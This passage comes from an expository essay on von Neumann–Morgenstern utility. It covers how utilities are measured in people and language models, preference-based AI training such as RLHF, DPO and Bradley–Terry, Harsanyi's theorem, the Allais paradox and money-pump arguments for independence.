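where w is a weight that need not equal the probability. Earlier experiments had put w(1/3) at about 1/3 and w(2/3) at about 0.51. With these weights, 13,329 francs has a utility of 0.51, close to the first method's 14,244 francs for utility 1/2. After the correction, the four sets of answers no longer differed significantly. The first method needs no correction, because the same weights apply at every step and the steps remain equal.

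The correction used the same weights for everyone, and the agreement is between group averages. The choices were hypothetical, because real payments of this size would have been too expensive. Abdellaoui and colleagues add that the agreement between the first two methods is psychologically unsurprising, because students comparing the bets may already be weighing how strongly they prefer one amount to another.

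The result gives some support to Harsanyi's view. Earlier studies had found that risky and riskless utility differ, but they assumed expected utility, so any distortion of probabilities would have appeared as a difference between the two utilities. However, the students' choices violated expected utility, and under prospect theory part of their caution came from the probability weights. An agent who obeys the vNM axioms has w(p) = p, so any caution must appear in u itself. The experiment doesn't show whether u would still match strength of preference for such an agent.

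### Harsanyi's theorem

The meaning of the scale also matters when we add up the utilities of different people. In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem about a planner who chooses for a whole society, which Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, restate and extend. Suppose each person i has a vNM utility uᵢ, the planner has a vNM utility W, and the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is. Then there are numbers k₁, …, kₙ and β such that

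W = k₁u₁ + … + kₙuₙ + β.

The assumption about indifference implies that the planner's utility for a lottery depends only on the individuals' utilities for it. When we mix two lotteries, each individual's utility for the mixture is the weighted average of their utilities for the two, and the same is true of the planner. Because the planner's utility preserves these averages, it is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant.

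Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that it says nothing about well-being unless vNM utility measures it. Suppose two people each have a vNM utility equal to the square root of their well-being, and the planner gives equal weight to these utilities:

| Option | Well-being | Total well-being | vNM utilities | Sum of vNM utilities |
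|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 and 0 | 10 |
| Second | 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 and 6 | 12 |

The planner satisfies Harsanyi's conditions and chooses the second option, but a utilitarian would choose the first. The theorem is correct, but the utilities in its sum need not be amounts of well-being.

The weights alone also don't show whose interests count for more. Coulhon and Mongin note, following Sen, that Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single given list of utilities. If we replace u₁ with 100u₁, we must divide k₁ by 100 to keep the same ranking. Coulhon and Mongin prove a version in which one rule applies to every list, with fixed weights that are equal if the rule treats everyone alike. But the planner's ranking then depends on which of each person's many valid utilities we use.

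John Broome developed the main reply to Sen and Weymark in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He questions whether well-being has a separate scale for vNM utility to distort. On this view, amounts of well-being get their meaning from how we weigh gains against losses, including gains and losses in different possible outcomes. If an even chance of a gain balances an even chance of a loss, judged by the person's own good, then the gain and the loss are equal amounts of well-being. The numbers 100 and 36 in the example would have no meaning apart from the utilities 10 and 6.

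This reply is convincing only if nothing else gives those numbers a meaning. People who trust their judgments of strength of preference, or think the choice between the two robots measures the gaps, have a scale that doesn't depend on risk. They can't assume vNM utility is an affine function of that scale.

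## How can the utilities be measured?

The proof of the theorem assigns each trajectory a utility by comparing it with gambles between two fixed trajectories. When this procedure is carried out as an interview, it is called the standard gamble.

### The standard gamble

To measure the designer's utility for a late delivery (b), the interviewer offers a choice between b for certain and a gamble that yields an on-time delivery (a) with probability p and a fall (d) otherwise. The interviewer changes p until the designer is indifferent between the two. If a has utility 1 and d has utility 0, the utility of b is that value of p.

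Few people can name the right p at once, but they can answer a series of simpler questions:

| Chance of a in the gamble | The designer chooses | So the utility of b is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | b | above 0.5 |
| 0.75 | b | above 0.75 |
| 0.875 | b | above 0.875 |
| 0.9375 | the gamble | between 0.875 and 0.9375 |

Each answer halves the range, so three more answers put the utility between 0.898 and 0.906. For n trajectories, the interviewer needs n − 2 such series of questions, one for each trajectory apart from the two references. The procedure also works for outcomes other than money. Health economists use it to value illnesses, often with full health and death as the references.

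These questions always produce a number, even if the designer breaks the axioms, so a careful interviewer asks more questions than are needed to set the scale. For example, the interviewer can measure b again with gambles between a and c, the parcel left at the depot. The designer's earlier answers imply indifference between b and the gamble when the probability of a is p = 0.75. If the designer says 0.85 instead, this measurement gives b a utility of 0.94, while the first gave 0.9, so no vNM utility fits all the answers.

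### Gambling at Harvard

Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, were among the first to measure utilities in a laboratory. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, describes how they did it. From February to May 1949, ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen gambled for small sums with a dollar they received at the start of each session. A card showed a hand of poker dice, the odds of beating it and a prize. A subject could keep their money or roll five dice, in which case they would win the prize if they beat the hand and lose 5 cents if they didn't.

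Mosteller and Nogee kept the odds of each hand fixed and varied the prize, because they thought people understood amounts of money better than probabilities. They gave no change in money a utility of 0 and the loss of 5 cents a utility of −1. If a subject wins with probability p and is indifferent between playing and refusing when the prize is x, then

p·u(x) − (1−p) = 0, so u(x) = (1−p)/p.

For example, a subject beats one of the hands 33.22% of the time, so the prize that makes the subject indifferent has a utility of about 2. The experiment used seven hands, with chances of winning from 66.67% down to 0.98%, to find the prizes with utilities of about 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 101.

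Subjects often accepted a bet on one occasion and refused the same bet on another. Mosteller and Nogee therefore counted a subject as indifferent to a bet the subject accepted half the time. They borrowed this idea from the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, who had used it to measure sensations such as the brightness of lights.

Mosteller and Nogee found a utility curve for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to be risk averse and the guardsmen risk seeking. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1950 that the students insisted on fair odds, while the guardsmen would accept worse. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices about more complicated bets with two hands and two prizes. They admitted that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped", but thought they pointed in the right direction.

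Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, made three criticisms of the experiment. It did not systematically test whether the ratios of utility gaps were meaningful, which a second measurement of b would have done. Almost every choice was between gambling and not gambling, so a taste for gambling itself would have distorted the results as much as possible. The calculation also assumed that subjects took the stated probabilities at face value.

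The last criticism is the hardest to answer with data of this kind. Suppose a subject is indifferent between refusing a bet and taking an even chance of winning 7 cents or losing 5. On Mosteller and Nogee's method, winning 7 cents has a utility of 1, so the subject dislikes losing 5 cents as much as they like winning 7. But the choice fits just as well if the subject values every cent equally and treats the even chance as a chance of 5 in 12, since 5/12 × 7 = 7/12 × 5.

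Davidson and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by asking students to choose between two gambles on the same event. If a student considers the event as likely as not, the probabilities cancel, and indifference between the gambles shows that two differences in utility are equal. Starting from a loss of 4 cents and a gain of 6 cents, they looked for four more amounts to complete a scale with equal steps in utility. They concluded that one can measure utility on an interval scale for some people in suitable circumstances.

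Utility was harder to measure for outcomes other than money. Davidson and Suppes (1956) tried to do so in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*. According to Moscati, the subjects were seven music students who chose between gambles for classical records, and many of their choices were intransitive. Trajectories are more like records than sums of money, because they have no obvious order that everyone agrees on.

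### Different questions, different curves

Instead of fixing the certain outcome and varying the probability, as in the standard gamble, an interviewer can fix the gamble and vary the certain outcome. Suppose the robot can be late by any number of minutes, and the designer says that a certain delay of 35 minutes would be just as good as an even chance of arriving on time or an hour late. If we give on-time arrival utility 1 and an hour's delay utility 0, the 35-minute delay has utility 0.5.

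Suppose a person judges a certain delay of 35 minutes to be as good as an even chance of arriving on time or an hour late. If we then ask what chance of arriving on time, with an hour's delay otherwise, is as good as a certain delay of 35 minutes, the axioms require the answer 0.5. Many people would give a higher answer, such as 0.6, so the two questions yield different utilities for the same delay.

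Part of the explanation is that people start from different numbers in the two tasks. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, studied people who choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. They argued that someone pricing a gamble starts with the amount to win and adjusts it downwards for its other features, whereas a choice has no natural starting point. A designer who starts from on-time arrival and adjusts too little will name too short a delay.

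Another possible cause comes from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight than gains of the same size. When the interviewer fixes a guaranteed delay of 35 minutes, the designer may take it as the reference point. The hour's delay then feels like a loss, and the designer demands a better chance of arriving on time to make up for it. This is less likely to happen when the interviewer varies the guaranteed delay instead.

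Distorted probabilities are a separate problem that affects both kinds of question. If a person gives a 2/3 chance a weight of only 0.51, as in Abdellaoui and colleagues' correction, either method gives a utility of 0.67 for an outcome whose true utility is 0.51. A 1/3 chance produces almost no error, so the shape of the measured curve depends on which probabilities the interviewer uses.

Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published a way around this in 1996, called the trade-off method. It is the method that Abdellaoui and colleagues used for their first set of questions. Let w be the weight that a person gives to the 1/3 chance of the larger prize. The first answer, t₁, satisfies

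w·U(t₁) + (1−w)·U(1,000) = w·U(5,000) + (1−w)·U(2,000),

which we can rearrange as

w·[U(t₁) − U(5,000)] = (1−w)·[U(2,000) − U(1,000)].

The next question puts t₁ in the place of 5,000 and asks for t₂. The right-hand side stays the same, so

w·[U(t₂) − U(t₁)] = w·[U(t₁) − U(5,000)].

We can divide by w without knowing its value, as long as the person distorts the probability the same way both times.

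The method has drawbacks. Each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. A subject who notices that answers are reused can also name a large t₁ to get better bets later. And the outcomes have to vary finely enough for an exact match, so the method would work with minutes of delay but not with the four trajectories a, b, c and d.

### Utilities from choice frequencies

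An AI developer who wants to know what people think of thousands of trajectories, or of a chatbot's responses, can't take each person through a standard gamble. It is quicker to show people two at a time and ask which is better. This gives only an order, but people don't always give the same answer, and the Bradley–Terry model turns their inconsistency into a measurement. If r(x) and r(y) are the values of x and y, the model says that a person chooses x over y with probability

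P = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x) − r(y)]).

Solving for the gap gives

r(x) − r(y) = ln[P / (1−P)].

If people choose x over y 73% of the time, the utility gap between x and y is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If they also choose y over z 73% of the time, the gap between x and z is about 2, so we would expect them to choose x over z about 88% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived by assuming that each option appears better or worse than it is by a random error, and that the person picks whichever appears better. The formula follows if the difference between the two errors has a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. The choice probabilities depend only on the gaps between values, so adding the same number to every value changes nothing, and the zero is arbitrary. The unit is the spread of the errors, which the formula sets to a standard size. This size is also arbitrary, because doubling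 both the errors and the gaps would leave the choice probabilities unchanged. The values are therefore fixed only up to a positive affine transformation, like a vNM utility.

But the gaps come from an assumption about errors, and nobody has chosen between lotteries. Thurstone assumed normally distributed errors instead. The following table takes the gap behind a 73% choice rate as the unit under each assumption:

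| Choice rate | Gap with logistic errors | Gap with normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |

If a person chose the better option every time, the estimated gaps in utility would be infinite under either assumption. This method can therefore recover only the order of preferences for an agent that obeys the vNM axioms perfectly.

People may also easily tell which of two outcomes is better without the difference mattering much to them. Suppose 99% of answers favour a over b, 99% favour b over c, and 99% favour c over d. Utilities inferred from these percentages would be equally spaced, such as 3, 2, 1 and 0. They would make "ramp" the worst of the robot's three policies, although the designer's answers to the standard gamble made it the best. Almost everyone agrees that an on-time delivery is better than a late one, but this designer would not risk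 much to get it.

### From clips to chatbots

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used comparisons of this kind to train agents in simulated environments and video games. They showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward function to their preferences, taking a clip's value to be the sum of the rewards for its steps. The agent then learned to maximise this reward. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

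*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes how developers train language models on human feedback. The standard method is to train a reward model on people's choices between responses, then train the language model to maximise its expected reward, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, but still assumes the Bradley–Terry formula. Some newer methods drop that assumption. KTO, for example, needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each response.

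A chatbot's response is a lottery, because the model samples its words at random. Maximising expected reward therefore treats Bradley–Terry values as vNM utilities. This is correct only if the differences in value inferred from how consistently people choose one option over another match the differences implied by the risks they would accept.

Another difficulty is that the choices usually come from many people. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who rank red above green above blue, and three who rank blue above red above green. Across all their pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2. The Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices therefore gives red the highest value, although three of the five people like blue best. The gaps between the fitted values reflect disagreement between people rather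 than the strength of any one person's preferences.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that comparisons of responses are the wrong kind of data. They prove that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can always find the developer's preferred model. Suppose two language models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Because their comparisons are identical, an algorithm must pick the same model for both developers, and that model will be the wrong choice for one of them.

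The proof is correct, but it applies to comparisons between single responses to the same prompt. A developer could also say which of the two models they prefer, or which of two lotteries over responses. The standard gamble uses only judgments about which of two options is better. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying lottery choices in future work.

One way to measure the utilities is to ask people what an improvement is worth in money. Five people did this for pairs of responses to more than 25,000 prompts, stating the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, though no money changed hands. This took them roughly 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. On a small set of shared examples, their judgments agreed about 67% of the time.

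Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model with DPO and another with a version of DPO that fits its reward gaps to the stated amounts. On new examples, the second model's squared error in predicting those amounts was 55.92% lower. This suggests that the amounts contain real information, since random numbers would not have helped. The second model's advantage over the first is less surprising, because only the second was trained on the amounts.

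The effect on the models' behaviour was mixed. In one small test, the models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could compare whole models directly. The new method picked the preferred model in 90% of cases and DPO in 83%. In ordinary chatbot training, the two methods ranked the better response first almost equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the comparisons were weighted by the amounts people stated, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, so the new method did better where people said it mattered. It did worse on matters of style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the model trained with the new method won 5.9% of contests and the DPO model won 3.8%. Whitfill and Slocum describe this as almost 55% more wins, but both models lost the great majority of contests. The two performed about equally on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

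The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that each extra dollar is worth the same. Suppose a labeller would pay $1 to correct a spelling mistake and $100 to correct dangerous medical advice. Correcting the advice adds 100 times as much utility as correcting the spelling only if this assumption holds. The assumption also implies that the labeller is risk-neutral about money, but Mosteller and Nogee's students were not, even when only a few cents were at stake.

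Others look for signs of preference strength in data that developers can collect anyway. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the time people take to choose, because faster choices often indicate stronger preferences. Some people are faster than others, so the method only compares response times from the same person, and it uses only their ranking. If someone takes 1.2 seconds to choose between one pair and 2.3 seconds for another, the difference in utility should be larger for the first pair. In tests with simulated choices and response times, the method needed 61 to 83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry model to do equally well. Like willingness to pay, response times may show how much people care about a difference, but they don't show which risks people would take for it.

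### Do language models have vNM utilities?

One can ask language models the same questions as people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, from a list of 500 and made them choose between the two. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted utilities to the choice frequencies with Thurstone's model. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle.

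They then added lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. For each lottery, they compared the utility fitted to the model's choices with the expected utility of its outcomes. The average difference was smaller in more capable models. The same was true when a model had to estimate the chances itself, such as when an outcome depended on a future election.

This tests both the four axioms and the assumption that errors are normally distributed. The utilities came from choice frequencies, so the gaps between them depend on the second assumption. A model could obey all four axioms and still fail if its errors followed another pattern. The success of the larger models suggests that their choice frequencies and attitudes to risk give roughly the same scale. But a small average difference doesn't show that a model obeys independence, since the model could still rank many pairs of similar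 lotteries inconsistently.

Direct tests of the axioms have been less favourable. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Tak and colleagues tested language models on all four axioms and found widespread violations, but considerably fewer in models that reasoned at length before answering. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models almost always expressed a preference between portfolios and respected stochastic dominance, but that adding a third option clearly worse than one of the original two changed the odds between those two. This is a problem for estimating utilities from choice frequencies, because the usual extension of Bradley–Terry to three or more options requires those odds to stay the same. It doesn't violate vNM independence, which is about mixtures of lotteries.

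When a model's choices conflict with expected utility, it may also be unclear which axiom they violate. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes that the Allais pattern, the best-known conflict of this kind in people, can count as a violation of either independence or completeness.

Andrews recommends tests designed for a finite number of choices. In one of them, a model spends a budget on securities, each of which pays out in one possible state of the world, and does this again at different prices. The purchases satisfy a mathematical condition exactly when some set of beliefs and some concave utility for money would explain them all. The test doesn't require an assumption about errors or anyone's opinion of the right answer. Andrews points out that a model that passes could still have a terrible utility function.

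Utilities that fit a model's choices well may still predict little about what it does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the comparisons of outcomes, without lotteries, on seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices that had not been used to fit them. They then set the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would bring about a certain outcome if the work won a competition. In 51.2% of cases, judges preferred the work done for an outcome that the model valued highly, which is no better than chance. When the prompt urged the model to do well, judges preferred the result in 76.8% of cases. The theorem allows this, because its utilities only summarise a ranking. But a developer who has measured a model's utilities by asking it to choose between outcomes cannot assume that the model will work to bring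 about the ones it ranks highest.

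## Should preferences satisfy independence?

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence. It consists of two choices, which we can write as draws from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
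| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

A gives 100 million for certain. B gives 500 million with probability 0.1, 100 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. C is an 11% chance of 100 million, and D a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people choose A over B and D over C, but no utility function allows both:

- A ≻ B requires 0.11u(100) > 0.1u(500) + 0.01u(0).
- D ≻ C requires 0.1u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

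Each line leaves out the term for tickets 12–100 because it is the same on both sides. Independence requires the agent to ignore these tickets too. A and B then differ in exactly the way C and D do.

### What people choose

Kahneman and Tversky repeated the test in 1979 with smaller hypothetical prizes. In the first choice, 82% of people chose 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, 83% chose a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400. They also reported that 61% made both majority choices, which is slightly inconsistent with the other figures because shares of 82% and 83% must overlap in at least 65% of people. The raw data are lost.

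The pattern depends heavily on how experimenters set up the choices. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox fragile. A companion paper, *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022), gives the totals. The Allais pattern was significantly more common than its reverse (B and C) in 38 experiments, the reverse was significantly more common in 16, and the difference was not significant in 27.

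Some of the contrasts are large. The table uses experiments by John Conlisk (1989), Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012), and Blavatskyy (2013), with the top prize in 2010 dollars:

| Experiment | Top prize | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern | Fits expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, simple lotteries | $8.8 million, hypothetical | 43.6% | 6.8% | 49.6% |
| Conlisk, compound lotteries | $8.8 million, hypothetical | 10.8% | 17.0% | 72.2% |
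| Huck and Müller, students | $5.7 million, hypothetical | 28.6% | 7.1% | 64.3% |
| Huck and Müller, students | $28, real | 6.8% | 1.4% | 91.9% |
| Blavatskyy, even split | $34, real | 4.3% | 44.3% | 51.4% |

In Allais's version, B moves 11 percentage points of probability away from A's middle prize, ten to the top prize and one to nothing. Experiments with an even split, where half the shifted probability goes to each, tend to produce the reverse pattern. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that Allais's uneven split matters because the 10% and 11% chances in the second choice look almost the same. The Allais pattern is also more common when the middle prize is close to the top one, as it was in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment.

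It is harder to tell whether real money makes a difference, because experimenters can rarely afford to pay the large prizes. In the review's statistical model, real payment lowered the chance of the Allais pattern by about 10 percentage points, but this estimate was not significant after allowing for similarities between experiments in the same article (p = 0.109).

The pattern's fragility doesn't defend expected utility, since the reverse pattern also violates independence. People who chose at random would fit expected utility half the time, so the figures of 49.6% and 51.4% don't support the theory. But Conlisk's result suggests that some people accept independence when they can see the stages of a gamble, and make mistakes when reducing those stages to a single lottery.

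Allais's second example, the common-ratio effect, raises the question of whether some apparent violations of independence are noise. Many people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Both chances of winning are four times smaller in the second choice, which should not affect the ranking if preferences satisfy independence. Blavatskyy and colleagues found this effect in 85 of 143 experimental designs and its reverse in 15.

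Random errors can produce the same pattern. Suppose a person's true preferences obey expected utility, but Bradley–Terry errors make them choose the better of two options only 73% of the time. If we divide all the chances of winning by ten, the utility gap shrinks to a tenth, and they choose the better option only 52% of the time. About 35% of pairs of choices will then show the common-ratio effect and only 14% its reverse. In 2024, McGranaghan and colleagues asked people to value lotteries instead of choosing between them, partly to avoid this bias, and found no systematic effect.

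Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations can be biased too. They propose counting a violation only when people choose the safe option more than half the time in one problem and less than half in the other. The kind of error just described doesn't produce such a switch. By this stricter test, 41% of the 143 designs show the common-ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, both figures are 10%, partly because their experiments went beyond the range of prizes and probabilities earlier researchers favoured.

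Even the stricter test can mislead when the data come from a group. Suppose 60% of people moderately prefer the safe option and 40% strongly prefer the risky one. Scaling down the probabilities makes the first group choose almost at random, while the second still mostly chooses the risky option. The majority choice can then switch from safe to risky even though nobody's underlying preferences violate independence.

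Researchers also dispute what causes the remaining violations. The usual explanation is that people value certainty. Stecher and two co-authors (2020) found little evidence for this in their experiments, and attribute the pattern to a dislike of receiving nothing, which only option A of Allais's four rules out.

### Mistake or reasonable preference?

People's choices can't show whether rationality requires independence, because someone who violates it may be making a mistake, as people do in arithmetic. In his study of the 1952 Paris conference on risk, where the debate began, Mongin (2019) stresses that Allais's own argument was normative. Allais thought a reasonable person could choose A and D. Decision theorists began using the paradox mainly as an empirical refutation of expected utility only in the late 1970s.

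Leonard Savage, who defended expected utility, first chose A and D. He then arranged the options by ticket, as in the table above, saw that tickets 12–100 made no difference within either pair, and changed his second choice to C. He regarded his original choice of D as an error.

Allais denied that one should assess each ticket separately. He held, against von Neumann and Morgenstern, that the possible results of a lottery can complement each other even though only one of them happens. In his view, the 1% chance of nothing spoils B because everything else about B is so good, whereas D already has a 90% chance of nothing. According to John Quiggin, Allais wanted to treat the utility of wealth under certainty and the attitude to uncertainty as separate quantities. One can instead try to save the axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that winning nothing after turning down a fortune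 counts as worse than simply winning nothing.

### What is left of the theorem

An agent that violates independence, like the designer who dislikes variance, can still have a utility function on lotteries. With finitely many trajectories, Debreu's theorem gives a continuous one if the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous in his sense. *Axiomatic treatments of utility from von Neumann & Morgenstern onward* (Smith, 2007) reports a related theorem by Fishburn. Fishburn's theorem adds the condition that a mixture of a better and a worse lottery ranks between the two, and gives a utility that rises continuously with the weight on the better one. But without the averaging property, we can't calculate a lottery's utility from one number per trajectory.

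Rank-dependent utility, which Quiggin introduced in 1982, needs only a little more than those numbers. Let G(τ) again be the probability of getting τ or something better. For the robot, the value of a lottery is

V = u(d) + w(G(c))·[u(c) − u(d)] + w(G(b))·[u(b) − u(c)] + w(G(a))·[u(a) − u(b)].

The weighting function w is increasing, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p, the agent maximizes expected utility. If w(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because it gives every uncertain improvement a weight smaller than its probability.

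This w also makes the Allais pattern possible. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe Allais's example as a challenge to the principle that utility is linear in probabilities, because the step from 0.99 to 1 matters more to people than the step from 0.10 to 0.11. Under w(p) = p², the first step raises w by 0.0199 and the second by only 0.0021. If the utilities of 500 million, 100 million and nothing are 1, 0.6 and 0, then A scores 0.6 against 0.592 for B, and D scores 0.01 against 0.007 for C.

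For the robot, let the utilities of a, b, c and d be 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0 as before. "Stairs only if dry" is 0.7a + 0.3c, so it always yields at least c, and yields a with probability 0.7. Its value is

V = 1 × 0.6 + 0.49 × 0.3 + 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.796,

compared with an expected utility of 0.88. "Stairs" drops from 0.80 to 0.64, and "ramp" stays at 0.90 because it involves no risk.

Fishburn also studied a more radical theory that compares two lotteries using a function of both. It can represent preference cycles, so it gives up transitivity as well.

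### The sequential argument

The main argument for independence looks at what happens when an agent chooses more than once. Suppose the ramp is closed, and the caretaker has put grit on the stairs so that the robot falls on wet stairs only three times in ten. The rank-dependent designer faces this decision tree:

1. Before anyone knows the weather, the designer can pay a fee to bind the robot to climb whatever happens. The fee lowers the utility of every outcome by 0.01.
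2. The stairs turn out dry with probability 0.7 or wet with probability 0.3. On dry stairs the robot always climbs.
3. If the stairs are wet and the designer hasn't paid, the designer chooses between climbing, which gives 0.7a + 0.3d, and staying at the depot, which gives c.

Seen from the start, there are three possible plans:

| Plan | If dry | If wet | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee and climb | a, less the fee | 0.7a + 0.3d, less the fee | 0.818 |
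| Don't pay, climb anyway | a | 0.7a + 0.3d | 0.828 |
| Don't pay, stay if wet | a | c | 0.796 |

The designer likes the second plan best. But once the stairs are wet, climbing is worth only 0.7² = 0.49, while staying is worth 0.6, so the designer will keep the robot at the depot. A designer who foresees this pays the fee and gets the same result as under the second plan, minus 0.01 in every case.

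A designer who doesn't foresee it can do even worse. Suppose the robot's instructions are to stay if the stairs are wet. The designer pays 0.01 to have it climb instead, then pays another 0.01 to restore the original instructions when the stairs turn out wet. The robot does what it would have done anyway, and the designer has paid twice. This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look worthwhile but together produce a certain loss. An expected-utility designer avoids it because climbing is better both before the weather is known (0.91 against 0.88) and after the stairs turn out wet (0.7 against 0.6).

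The same problem arises beyond rank-dependent utility. *Money pumping*, an online essay, describes the general case. An agent whose preferences are complete but violate independence will sometimes prefer one plan before a draw, even though it would find the other plan at least as good after the draw, whatever the result.

A popular version of the argument, summed up in the essay *On The Independence Axiom*, omits three assumptions needed to infer from such cases that anyone who violates the axiom is open to exploitation. The agent must care only about the final probabilities. When it reaches a choice, it must judge its options as if it were starting there. Finally, a rational agent must not change its plan merely because time has passed. Together these assumptions imply independence. If the stairs are wet, the agent must rank climbing and staying the same way it ranks the two whole plans,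 which differ only in what it does when the stairs are wet.

### Three replies

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina rejected the second assumption. He argued that an agent that violates independence has no reason to forget the risks it has already borne. If the stairs turn out to be wet, the designer should remember that they had a 0.7 chance of being dry and still compare the whole lotteries, 0.828 against 0.796. The robot then climbs as planned, and nobody can sell the designer a commitment. Machina's example was a mother who has one treat for two children and would rather toss a coin than give it to either child. If she forgot the toss as soon as it was over, she would want to toss again.

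The drawback of this reply is that choices depend on events that can no longer happen. Two robots in front of the same wet stairs, with the same options and the same preferences over whole lotteries, may act differently because the forecasts that morning were different. A trajectory records only what happened, so such a robot needs extra memory for the probabilities of what didn't. It also can't plan backwards using a single value for each situation, for much the same reason that a median maximiser can't.

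Edward McClennen's answer, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), was resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out because it adopted that plan, even if it would choose differently if it were starting afresh. The resolute designer lets the robot climb and doesn't pay the fee. This avoids the loss but gives up the idea that a rational agent acts on its preferences at the moment of choice. If the agent still prefers to stay at the depot, it acts against that preference. If adopting the plan has changed the preference, McClennen needs to explain why a past decision should change it when the remaining options are the same.

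The objection matters less for a machine with a fixed policy, because the designer chooses only once and the robot has no second set of preferences to overcome. The problem returns if the designer can intervene during the run or the robot re-plans at each step.

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak defends rank-dependent weighting as rational and calls her version risk-weighted expected utility. Most earlier supporters of the theory had offered it only as a description of how people choose. On her view, an agent has to decide how much to care about what happens in the worse cases, as well as how good and how likely each outcome is. A cautious w represents that decision. Two plans with the same consequence on dry stairs may still differ in how that consequence relates to the plan's other possible consequences, for example in whether it protects against a bad result overall.

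A Buchak agent that judges each choice afresh has to accept the losses in the tree. It may also refuse free information, since learning the weather can lead it to make a choice that it now wants to avoid. Buchak's defenders can reply that, judged from the start, paying the fee is better than what the designer would otherwise do (0.818 against 0.796). People pay for similar commitments, such as savings accounts that they can't touch. But the designer is protecting the plan against their own later choice, which wouldn't be necessary if both choices followed the same ranking.

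### How far do money pumps go?

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) is the most systematic recent defence of the axioms using such arguments. Gustafsson claims to give compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and a form of independence that concerns strict preference, but he makes a weaker claim for continuity.

Gustafsson, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, shows that different versions of independence need different assumptions to defend them, and support expected utility to different degrees. An agent violates the indifference form if it is indifferent between L and M but strictly prefers a mixture containing L to the same mixture with M in its place. When the time comes to choose, it loses nothing by taking L as planned, so the decision tree alone doesn't force it into a loss. To build a money pump,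 one has to improve M slightly, so that the agent will choose it, and assume that the improvement is too small to change the agent's preference between the mixtures. The argument for the strict form doesn't need this step whenever the agent reverses its ranking, as the rank-dependent designer does.

The case for independence is therefore strong for an agent that keeps re-evaluating its options and looks only forward, because without independence it can end up with less than it could have had, whatever happens. But the money pump doesn't work against someone who accepts Machina's view that past risks can matter to current preferences, and replying that the past shouldn't matter comes close to assuming the axiom. It also doesn't work against an agent that follows a fixed policy. For a designer, the question is partly practical, because independence makes it possible to solve a long task piece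 by piece. Without it, the agent must either fix the whole plan in advance or keep track of past risks.

### Chance and the agent's own randomising

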